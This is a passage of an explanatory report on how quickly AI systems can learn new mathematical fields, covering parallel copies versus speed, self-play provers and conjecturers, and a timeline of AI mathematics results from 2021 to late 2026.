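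Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a much bigger gap once AI systems outperform the best human programmers. They suppose that such systems would make the coding part of AI research about 100 times as fast, but estimate that the research as a whole would go only about 5 times as fast, because people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss results and choose what to try next. Amdahl's formula gives the same answer if about a fifth of the work stays at its old speed.

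### Does speed cost quality?

Developers can make a model faster by making it smaller or letting it reason for less time, but both usually make it less capable. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest reasoning settings as the most intelligent model, and GPT-6 Luna on a low setting as the quickest to finish a task, at 0.6 minutes. A forecast that combined Fable's ability with Luna's speed would not describe any existing model.

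The first AI to reach human level might even be slow. In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds*, one participant argued that an ordinary computer in 1997 could play chess as well as the best people, but only with vastly more time per move. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov that year, ran on a supercomputer. Another participant doubted that more time would have been enough for an ordinary computer, partly because it had so little memory. Either way, a human-level AI physicist that needed a whole data centre to think at half human speed would take 32 months to complete its doctorate, though AI physicists would later get faster, as chess programs did.

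Fast modes run the same model on better or less crowded hardware, so they need not make it less capable. Er reports no loss of quality on GDPval, although Cerebras, which sells the hardware, ran the test. Fast modes do cost more. TecAdmin lists one for Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast as normal, at twice the price per token.

### Why copies are no substitute for speed

Fast copies cost more partly because each one uses hardware that could have run many slow ones. A chip has to load the model's weights for each round of tokens, and it can use one loading for hundreds of copies at once. With only a few copies, each loading produces far fewer tokens. AI 2027 estimates that a thousand of the chips it expects in 2027 could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Each of the 1,000 copies would be 30 times as fast, but together they would write only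 about a fifteenth as much.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how the work divides up. Suppose a proof has 40 stages, each of which needs the result of the one before. Each stage has 25 possible approaches, which take an hour each to try, and only the last one works. A single copy at human speed needs 1,000 hours. If 25 copies try all the approaches at once, each stage takes an hour and the proof takes 40. Adding another 25,000 copies doesn't help, because they have nothing to do until the current stage is finished. Making the original 25 copies 50 times as fast cuts the time to 48 minutes.

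Copies are therefore most useful for wide searches, such as OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, which used about 10,000 agents. They are much less useful for getting an education. Sixteen copies at human speed would study for a total of 11,520 hours in a month, almost exactly as long as a doctorate takes. But each would have studied for only 720 hours, about as much as a doctoral student in the fifth month. The copies could share notes, and developers could train a new model on everything they had written, but someone would still have to turn what sixteen beginners had learned into one complete education.

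Once one AI has learned to be a good physicist, however, a company could run a thousand copies of it the same afternoon, whereas a university has to teach each new student from the beginning.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher think at 57 times human speed in October 2027. In one month, they do about 1.6 million person-years of thinking (330,000 × 57 ÷ 12). That is enough hours for more than a million doctorates. At their 2024 rate, American universities would need nearly 600 years to award that many in mathematics and statistics.

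Each copy has only 57 months to think, though, not 1.6 million years. Because it never stops, that equals about twenty working years for a person. If a line of thought would take one person thirty working years and each step depends on the last, it would still be unfinished at the end of October.

The copies would also probably duplicate some of each other's work, because they all have the same training and many would have the same ideas at the same time. Nobody knows how much this would reduce their output, but it could be a lot. If useful output grew only with the square root of the number of copies, for example, 330,000 of them would achieve as much as 574 that never duplicated any work, and the 1.6 million years would shrink to about 2,700.

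The total also counts only thinking. However many years of thinking the copies do in a month, the company's computers can run only one month's worth of experiments. This is why AI 2027 gives the AI researchers 6% of the leading company's computing power in 2027, while the share for experiments rises to 35% by the end of the year. More researchers would leave less computing power for testing their ideas. It forecasts that in early 2027, when the copies are superhuman only at coding, 300,000 of them would make AI progress just four times as fast.

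## Can an AI system learn a new field and extend it by itself?

The timetable for a month-long doctorate assumed that a machine learns as much from an hour of study as a person does. Suppose a model is asked to contribute to a subject that mathematicians opened up after its main training ended. It could draw on what it knows about neighbouring subjects, read the new papers, update its weights by training on them, or practise on problems that a computer can mark. These methods take very different amounts of time, and some of the learning would be lost by the next day.

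### Four ways of learning

| Way of learning | What the system learns | How fast | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training | Facts, methods and language from trillions of words | Weeks or months | Yes, but it stops at the cutoff date |
| Reading in the context window | The contents of particular texts | Minutes | Only while the text stays in the window, apart from saved notes |
| Later changes to the weights (continual learning) | Facts and skills from new material or from its own work | Days, for one hard problem | Yes, though new learning can overwrite old |
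| Practice against a checker | Which steps lead to a correct answer | Hours for chess, weeks for olympiad mathematics | Yes, because practice changes the weights |

Reading is the quickest way for a model to start learning a new subject. Fifty papers of 20,000 tokens each would fill a million-token context window, and the model could start using their definitions within minutes.

A model can also add to what it reads. In *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean*, Kasaura, Onda and colleagues (2025) had a model propose statements and try to prove them in Lean, a widely used proof checker. Before each new round, the model reread the theorems whose proofs Lean had accepted. This made its later proofs more likely to succeed, although its weights never changed.

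Changing a model's weights is slower and riskier. The main danger is "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on new material damages old skills. A model trained for a week on knot theory might become worse at calculus.

### Practice against a checker

Practice also changes the weights, but the system produces its own training material. It might start by trying to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It writes eight attempts, and the proof checker accepts three and rejects five. Training then adjusts the weights to make the steps in the three successful proofs more likely. Next the system tries something a little harder, such as proving that the square of an odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8.

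The problems have to get harder at the right pace. The system learns almost nothing from a problem if all eight of its attempts succeed, and it has no successful proof to learn from if all eight fail.

The most famous example of this kind of practice comes from board games, where a program can check results against the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. For each position, AlphaZero's neural network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. A search used these estimates to look ahead and find better moves than the network would have picked by itself. The program played both sides, and training then moved the network's estimates towards the moves favoured by the search and the actual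 result of the game.

AlphaZero began by playing at random. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. Its full chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, played on 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. After training, it played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none. But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each type of game, so nothing AlphaZero learned from chess helped it with shogi.

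Mathematics is harder to practise because it has no starting position. Every game of chess begins with the same 32 pieces, whereas a prover needs a supply of statements to prove. AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematical successor to AlphaZero, got them from people. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe its training:

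1. The network first read about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. It then studied about 300,000 individual proof steps that people had written in Lean.
3. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in many versions, which gave about 80 million formal statements.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, Lean checked the attempts, and training strengthened whatever had worked.

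The translations did not have to be accurate, because even a mistranslated problem is a statement that the system can try to prove or disprove. The last step took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each solution, far longer than the contestants had.

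It spent those days generating many variants of each problem, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and training on them until it could prove the original. A student stuck on a hard exercise does much the same by practising on easier ones.

This worked, but it took a great deal of computing. On past olympiad problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes of one chip's time per problem and 58.3% with 500 chip-days of practice per problem. The practice used 360,000 times as much computing to solve less than twice as many problems. With practice on variants, AlphaProof solved about three-quarters of the number theory problems but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. In a new field, it might do as well as in number theory or as poorly as in combinatorics.

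### Systems that set their own problems

AlphaProof's main training relied on a million problems that people had thought of, but a system that opened up a new field by itself would have to come up with its own problems.

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, trained one model to act as both a conjecturer, which proposed statements, and a prover, which tried to prove them. The conjecturer learned from the statements that the prover could only just prove, so its statements became harder as the prover improved. After generating 51.3 billion tokens in training, the system proved 28.5% of the statements in the LeanWorkbook collection. The previous best was 13.1%, from a method that trained on successful proofs.

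This approach can produce statements that are difficult but not worth proving. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore added a third role, the Guide, to judge the quality of each new problem in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They gave the system 3,323 Lean problems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. In each round, the conjecturer wrote an easier problem related to each one still unsolved. The solver then attempted every original and new problem eight times, and Lean checked the attempts.

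The conjecturer's reward for a new problem was

(1 − s) × g,

where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeeded and g is the Guide's score for relevance and simplicity. If the solver succeeded twice in eight attempts, the first factor was 0.75. The conjecturer got nothing for a problem that the solver never proved, or for one that was among the easiest 30% of the round. It also got nothing if the Guide gave a score of zero, however well it had judged the difficulty.

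After 200 rounds, this model of 7 billion weights had solved more of the problems than a related model of 671 billion weights could solve in four attempts at each. The comparison is uneven, because the small model had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and had trained on the same problems throughout. A more informative comparison is with the small model's own results when it practised only on the original problems, which left 1,346 of them unsolved. When it also practised on problems it had written itself, it solved almost a tenth of those 1,346, though it also made more attempts in total.

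The whole run produced a little over six billion tokens. One copy writing 750 tokens a second would need about three months to write that much, but Bailey and colleagues shared the work among up to 64 processors.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Without the Guide, the conjecturer began writing long statements of the form "A or B or C", which eventually made up over 80% of its output. It produced more problems that the solver could learn to prove, but they were less useful. The share of the original problems that the system was expected to solve in the long run fell from 67.1% to 65.5%. When the conjecturer could not see the unsolved problems either, the system did no better than one that wrote no problems.

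Most of the benefit therefore came from having a list of goals, which people had supplied. This is good evidence that a system can work out how to reach goals people give it, but much weaker evidence about whether it could choose its own.

A conjecturer whose weights never changed also did worse, because the solver soon learned all it could from the conjecturer's problems. So the conjecturer has to keep learning, but that also allows it to drift. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) treats theorems as points in a network, linked when their meanings are similar, and proposes rewarding the conjecturer for spreading its statements more widely across the network. Statements can be too dull as well as too complicated, a problem *LeanConjecturer* (2025) calls the "triviality trap". Training on that system's conjectures still improved a model's proofs,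 particularly in topology and set theory.

### Knowing a lot and learning slowly

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks people overestimate AI because they judge it as they would a person. He borrows a distinction from psychology between crystallised intelligence, which is stored knowledge and practised skill, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to reason about new problems. The two are correlated in people, because only a quick learner can acquire a great deal of knowledge in a lifetime. A student who has mastered four branches of mathematics by 22 will probably pick up a fifth quickly. A model's knowledge of the same four branches is much weaker evidence that it would learn the fifth easily, because the model may have acquired that knowledge by reading thousands of textbooks.

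Greenblatt adds that models are relatively good at adapting within a short task and weaker at learning from experience over a longer period. Some attribute this to training, which includes enormous numbers of short tasks and very few that last for days. Greenblatt doubts this is the whole explanation, because he thinks a person who had only done eight-hour projects would struggle at the start of a year-long one but probably work out how to do it.

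*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should be measured by how quickly they adapt to new tasks. It cites François Chollet, who created the ARC tests and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. By Chollet's standard, AlphaZero was a very inefficient learner. A person who played ten games of chess a day for fifty years would play about 180,000 games, and AlphaZero trained on 240 times as many.

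But it took nine hours. Learning time depends on the number of examples a learner needs, N, and the rate at which it gets them, r:

time = N / r.

Suppose a chess player needs 50,000 games to become a grandmaster and plays 5,000 a year. That takes ten years. AlphaZero needed 880 times as many games, but it played about 1,360 per second, so it finished in about nine hours. When examples can be generated this quickly, a machine can need far more of them than a person does and still learn sooner. Formal mathematics is fairly similar, because a proof checker can check attempted proofs around the clock.

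The other reply to Greenblatt's point is that a system that has already read the literature has much less left to learn. A paper in a new subject may contain three new definitions and two hundred old ones, so the model needs to learn only the three, which it can keep in its context window while it works. A machine that could start with the 6,250 hours of research in a doctorate would need to run at about 9 times human speed to finish in a month, instead of the 16 times it would need otherwise. If it learned only a tenth as much per hour as a student, it would need to run at about 87 times human speed.

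Greenblatt thinks that by the time AI matches people at learning and at reasoning about new problems, it will already be far better than them in most fields, because it will have had much more training and will remember more of it. If he is right, a human-level learner would usually know a field already, and its first month would start with research.

Both replies are weaker when each example takes a long time. A month-long research project may end in a single verdict, success or failure. If a system needed a thousand verdicts, collecting them one after another at human speed would take 83 years. A thousand copies could do the projects in parallel in a month, but someone would still have to judge the results, and a proof checker can verify only whether the proofs are correct.

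### Continual learning in late 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman told reporters that AGI would arrive when models could learn continuously. Models in late 2026 still have knowledge cutoff dates, which a model that kept learning from its work would not have.

Notes make up for part of this. Astra did much better on the game worlds of ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning, because it could reuse the rules it had worked out. But those worlds are small. Over a month of research, the notes would have to contain everything that mattered each time the context window filled up.

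They would also have to carry things that are hard to write down, such as the sense a mathematician gets, after three weeks on a failed approach, of which arguments are likely to break.

AI systems can already learn in a lasting way, within narrow limits. AlphaProof took two or three days to adapt its weights to a single olympiad problem, so it could do this ten to fifteen times in a row in a month, and Hubert and colleagues note that the process can run on several problems at once. The solver that Bailey and colleagues trained kept improving on its list of problems for more than 200 rounds, with no sign of catastrophic forgetting. However, both systems worked on one kind of task, where answers could be graded perfectly, while most of what an employee learns in a new job isn't graded at all.

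If a thousand copies of an AI system each spent a month learning a different subject and changed their weights as they went, they would become a thousand different models. It isn't clear that anyone could merge them without losing much of what each had learned. Training a new model on all their checked proofs would be safer, and this approach suits mathematics unusually well because the proofs are known to be correct.

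Continual learning probably matters less for an AI's first contribution than for its later work. Proving a single theorem may require only a few weeks of notes. Developing a new subject over many months, with each stage relying on habits of thought formed in the previous one, would be much harder for a system that has to reread its own history every half hour.

### What a checker cannot supply

Mathematics has endless true statements, and nearly all of them are worthless. A proof checker accepts 4,817 + 2,306 = 7,123 as readily as it accepts the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. There are just as many possible definitions. The rules of arithmetic don't require anyone to single out the numbers with exactly two divisors, but number theory could hardly exist if nobody had.

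Programmers have tried to automate this kind of judgement since at least 1977, when a program called AM explored elementary mathematics with 243 hand-written rules of thumb. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to have a program learn the judgement instead. The program started with a few basic concepts, including addition, multiplication and divisibility. At each step it could combine existing concepts into a new definition, propose a conjecture or try to prove one. Each run lasted a minute and earned a point for every item it reached on a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems, which the researchers took from an introductory number theory book.

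A program that chose its steps at random found about 4 of the 180 items. The best hand-written rule, which favoured concepts that took few steps to build, found between 8 and 9. The researchers then had a language model write short programs that scored how interesting a concept was, test them in the game and rewrite the most successful ones. After 64 rounds, the best of these programs found about 24 items on average.

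The system got as far as powers and prime numbers but found few of the book's conjectures. By the time it reached prime numbers, it had collected so many useless concepts that it could do little with the primes. It also rated equality far too highly, which filled its theory with empty statements.

Reaching 24 items instead of 4 shows that a system can learn something about which concepts are worth having. But the reward came from a textbook, so the system was learning to predict which concepts people already found interesting. The language model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A leading model of late 2026 would presumably do far better, but it would be hard to tell whether it had good judgement or had been trained on the textbook.

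Bailey and colleagues also relied on human judgement. They read through generated problems, looked for flaws, and wrote instructions telling the Guide to give lower scores to problems with those flaws. They expect that for the hardest problems the Guide would have to learn for itself what a useful intermediate step looks like, because that changes as the solver improves. Hubert and colleagues note that olympiad problems use a fixed set of concepts while research keeps adding new ones, and they describe mathematical taste as an open question.

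A first contribution doesn't require much taste. Doctoral students often get their problem from a supervisor, and a machine could take one from the long published lists of open problems. Founding a new field requires more, and the formula for learning time implies that a machine would acquire that taste slowly. Mathematicians usually judge a definition by whether others still use it years later, so examples to learn from arrive very slowly. A system could judge definitions sooner by counting how many of its own proofs each one shortens. But this would favor definitions that help with the questions it is already working on, and might miss one that would help with a question nobody has asked yet.

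## How long did AI take to reach expert level in mathematics?

In 2021 a leading AI model was slightly worse than children at school arithmetic. In November 2026 another model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Machines took decades to go from beginner to champion in chess and Go, so five years is fast, though not the fastest recorded rise from beginner to expert.

### Chess, Go and photographs

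The research project AI Impacts has estimated how long machines took to cross the human range, from beginner to the best people, at several tasks. Chess is the easiest to measure because players and programs are rated on the same Elo scale. A beginner rates about 800, and Magnus Carlsen holds the human record of 2,882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that the crossing took 49 years, from 1957, when a program played at about 800, to 2006, when Rybka reached 2,902. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't prove that a program is the stronger player overall. The start date is less certain than the end date because it comes from a diagram whose author gave no source.

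In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) estimates that AI took more than 30 years to go from beating human beginners to surpassing the best players. She relies on informed guesses that programs could beat beginners by 1987, because early programs did not enter tournaments and so had no ratings. She puts the end of the crossing in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and a later version won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat him. For the video game StarCraft, AI Impacts (2020) gives about 20 years, but only from beginner to a high professional level.

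AI took three years to go from beating untrained people to beating a trained one at image classification, where the task is to say what a photograph shows, with five guesses allowed. Five untrained people tried it for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and their median error rate was 19%. A trained annotator had an error rate of 5.1%. One program beat the untrained median in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and another beat the trained annotator in 2015 with 4.5%.

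The human range is narrow in that last task. The annotators practised on a few hundred pictures, whereas a chess player needs years to get from a rating of 800 to 2,800. But human training time doesn't always predict how long machines take. People need years of training in both mathematics and chess, yet AI progressed faster in mathematics, probably because companies put far more money and computing power into language models than anyone ever put into chess.

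### From school sums to a publishable theorem

Mint reports that in 2021 OpenAI's model got 55% of a set of word problems right, while a group of children aged nine to twelve got 60%. A typical problem asked how much a farmer earns from the eggs left over after breakfast. By 2023 the company's best model could do the same test easily, and it scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. That is well above the average score, so 2023 is a reasonable date for AI overtaking the average adult at mathematics, even though that year's models could not reliably count the r's in "strawberry".

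Competition problems took about two more years. In mid-2023 OpenAI's best model solved 23% of the hardest problems in a test drawn from high-school competitions, and by the end of 2024 its successor scored 95%. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

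The first new research results came from AlphaEvolve, a specialised system in which a language model writes programs that search for better answers and then modifies the most successful ones. By late May 2025, two mathematicians and two DeepMind researchers had tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known answer for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other 8. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought an expert could have got any one of these results in a few months. The team needed a day or two for each, often in fields where none of them was an expert.

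General-purpose chatbots were less advanced. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts.

That same month Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT to prove a theorem about a popular method for finding the lowest point of a function, published by Yurii Nesterov in 1983. The method works like a ball rolling downhill, with each step depending partly on the steps before it, and for 42 years nobody had proved that it always settles at the bottom. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs, but Ryu picked out the steps that were right and fed them back. After about 12 hours of this, spread over three days, he had a proof for a simplified case, and the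 full proof followed a few days later. He thought a top optimisation journal would have published the result even if AI hadn't been involved.

This is the best date for a first publishable result from a general-purpose model, though Ryu chose the problem and did all the checking.

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians tested whether AI could do such work with less help. In their First Proof challenge, they gave entrants a week to prove ten lemmas, which are smaller results used in longer proofs. The mathematicians' own proofs were unpublished, so no model could have read them. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the public models of the time confidently offered proofs of all ten, but only two were right. OpenAI entered a model that was still in training, and experts thought that five or six of its proofs were probably correct. Human specialists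 also worked on OpenAI's entry during the week, although the rules required every mathematical idea to come from the AI.

At least a couple of the lemmas had been open for years before the organisers solved them, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Quanta Magazine compared the result to finishing graduate school.

### Problems that had defeated people

In 1946 Erdős conjectured that if n points are placed on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only very slightly faster than n when n is large. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and tilting the square into a rhombus whose shorter diagonal is also one unit long gives five. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements in which the number of pairs grows like n raised to a fixed power greater than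 1.

Quanta Magazine (2026) describes this proof as the first historically significant one from an AI model. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who helped check the proof, wrote that it was the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. Four months earlier, he had judged the models to be at about the level of a contest problem.

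People still did part of the work by locating the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning and rewriting it as a proper proof, according to an email from Cal Newport included in Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*. Within weeks, people had also improved substantially on the result. Thomas Bloom, who reviewed the model's output, explained that most people who had worked on the problem believed Erdős and tried to prove him right, while the model persisted with approaches a person might have dismissed as a waste of time.

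The announcement also did not establish when AI became able to do this. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* points out that a mathematician soon got GPT-5.5 Pro, a publicly available model, to reproduce the result. A counterexample is easier to find once you know that one exists, so this does not prove that the public model would have found it without that hint. But the ability may be somewhat older than the announcement, because nobody learns that a model can answer a question until someone asks the right one.

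Alberto (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, lists several old conjectures settled in July. On 10 July GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra took about an hour to prove the Cycle Double Cover conjecture, a 50-year-old statement about networks, although it had been told to spend at least eight. On 20 July Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. Both models were on general sale.

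On 1 August, OpenAI released results on ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. One result sets new limits on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens at roughly $2,000 for all ten, excluding failed attempts and the cost of building the model. An early version of GPT-6 Astra produced the arguments, and people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts. The model then rewrote each argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) notes that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step.

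One of the ten problems allows an especially direct comparison with a human education. Yuen (2026) says in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he spent a couple of years of graduate school on it, and that this led to some of his proudest work. The manuscripts were weaker as scholarship, and *Scientific American* reports that many experts grew frustrated as they read the nearly 250 pages.

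### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to moving fluids. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether the speed of a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. This question was one of seven Millennium Prize problems, of which people had solved one.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's AI system found a solution, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches while a smooth outside force acts on it. On 1 September staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones and several easier questions. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle one of the easier questions, about the Euler equations for frictionless fluids. The staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes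 and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to share each group's best ideas with the others. The proof arrived about 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into Lean.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems combined. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, which would make the Navier–Stokes share $6.5 million. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the cost at several million dollars.

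If 10,000 agents shared the 130 billion tokens evenly over 88 hours, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, which is slower than the standard mode of GPT-5.6 Sol. Together they used roughly 100 years of machine time. The effort was therefore fast because so many copies worked at once, and faster hardware might have shortened the 88 hours.

The proof also relied heavily on work by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, they had found a way to combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that blows up. But combining the flows made their outside force stop being smooth, which the prize rules do not allow. The agents found a way to keep the force smooth.

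The credit is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge announced their own AI-assisted proof of a closely related result, on the Euler equations with an outside force, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned of from their work, and whether private material from their use of Codex had contributed. He also alleged that Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author, which Bubeck denies. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It acknowledges that the pair proved their Euler result first, and points out that its own Euler proof needs no outside force. But it could not entirely rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had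 helped to improve its models. The dispute hardly changes the date, because on either account AI systems were producing new results of this kind by early September.

### October and November

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. The company told Scientific American that nearly all came from a single prompt to a single agent, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. A day later OpenAI withdrew one manuscript with a sign error and two others that relied on it, and it revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

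The best known of these results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean version. The conjecture concerns puzzles made of many small rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one determines the value of the other. In some puzzles you can satisfy nearly all the rules at once, and in others hardly any. According to the conjecture, telling these two kinds apart is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, had thought about the conjecture for more than a decade. Mint reports that when she suggested in August that AI might solve it one day, a colleague thought she was joking.

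Another manuscript made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of a function that encodes the distribution of the primes have real part exactly 1/2. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Until then, mathematicians had ruled out only a region that gets thinner as the imaginary part grows. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a person who had done this would have won an instant Fields Medal.

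Ten days later, on 16 October, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computer scientists had assumed since 1999 that the work needed to solve 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the number of unknowns, and hundreds of papers build on that assumption. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found a faster method and that the Lean check was finished the next day. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model found its core algorithm without human input. Because both companies reached the same result on the same day, it is unlikely that either just had a lucky run.

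The Riemann hypothesis took longer and involved more human direction. Alpöge and Claude worked on it for about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge chose the approach, which extends Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof uses a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced that technique with a chain of transformations, and credits Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge says Claude was far ahead of him near the end.

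He published the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but people have to check that it is the statement they meant. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) describes both checks. Volunteers confirmed that the statement matched the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Lean's mathematical library. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Separately written checkers also accepted the proof.

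NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026) reports that Brian Conrey, a leading specialist, doubted that any human had been close to finding the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions that Alessandro Maria Masullo was working alone on a proof, but it still had substantial gaps. The essay also reports that others soon compressed the Lean proof to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, so most of its original length was unnecessary.

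### How often did it fail?

OpenAI's unreleased model tried about 4,000 problems to get the results of 6 October and made progress on 372, a success rate of roughly 9%. The rate is approximate because some of the 372 are partial solutions and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough.

thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, gives a more demanding count, in which the release settled 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. That would be 18%, although any such ranking depends on who draws it up. Some specialists were less impressed. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and found seven relevant.

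Counting the failed attempts also raises the time per result. If each of the 4,000 attempts took three hours, the total was 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results. The total is close to the 11,600 hours of one American mathematics doctorate. An hour of ChatGPT Pro is very different from an hour of a student's time, but the comparison gives some idea of how little time a machine may need to produce many results, even with a 9% success rate. A mathematician who attempted thirty such problems in a career and solved 9% of them would solve two or three, which would be a distinguished record. A machine can attempt thousands in a few weeks, and proof checkers can identify many of the successes.

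Other success rates are harder to find. OpenAI worked on all six open Millennium problems in September and solved one. It did not say how many attempts it made for the ten results in August, but thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the model had failed on other major problems. Sutherland has asked the company to publish the problems its model could not solve. He also says, in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, that nobody can confirm the single-prompt account until outsiders can run the model. This leaves open how much help the model had, but does not cast doubt on the theorems.

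### Two durations

The table measures the time from two possible starting points to three results.

| Starting point | First publishable result (October 2025) | Unit distance (May 2026) | Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, slightly behind schoolchildren | about 4 years | 4½ years | 5 years |
| 2023, well above average on the SAT | about 2½ years | 3 years | 3½ years |

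AI therefore took between two and a half and four years to go from an average person's level to a first publishable result. The second row is the fairer comparison with humans, because people take the SAT at the end of high school and typically need another eleven years to finish a doctorate in mathematics.

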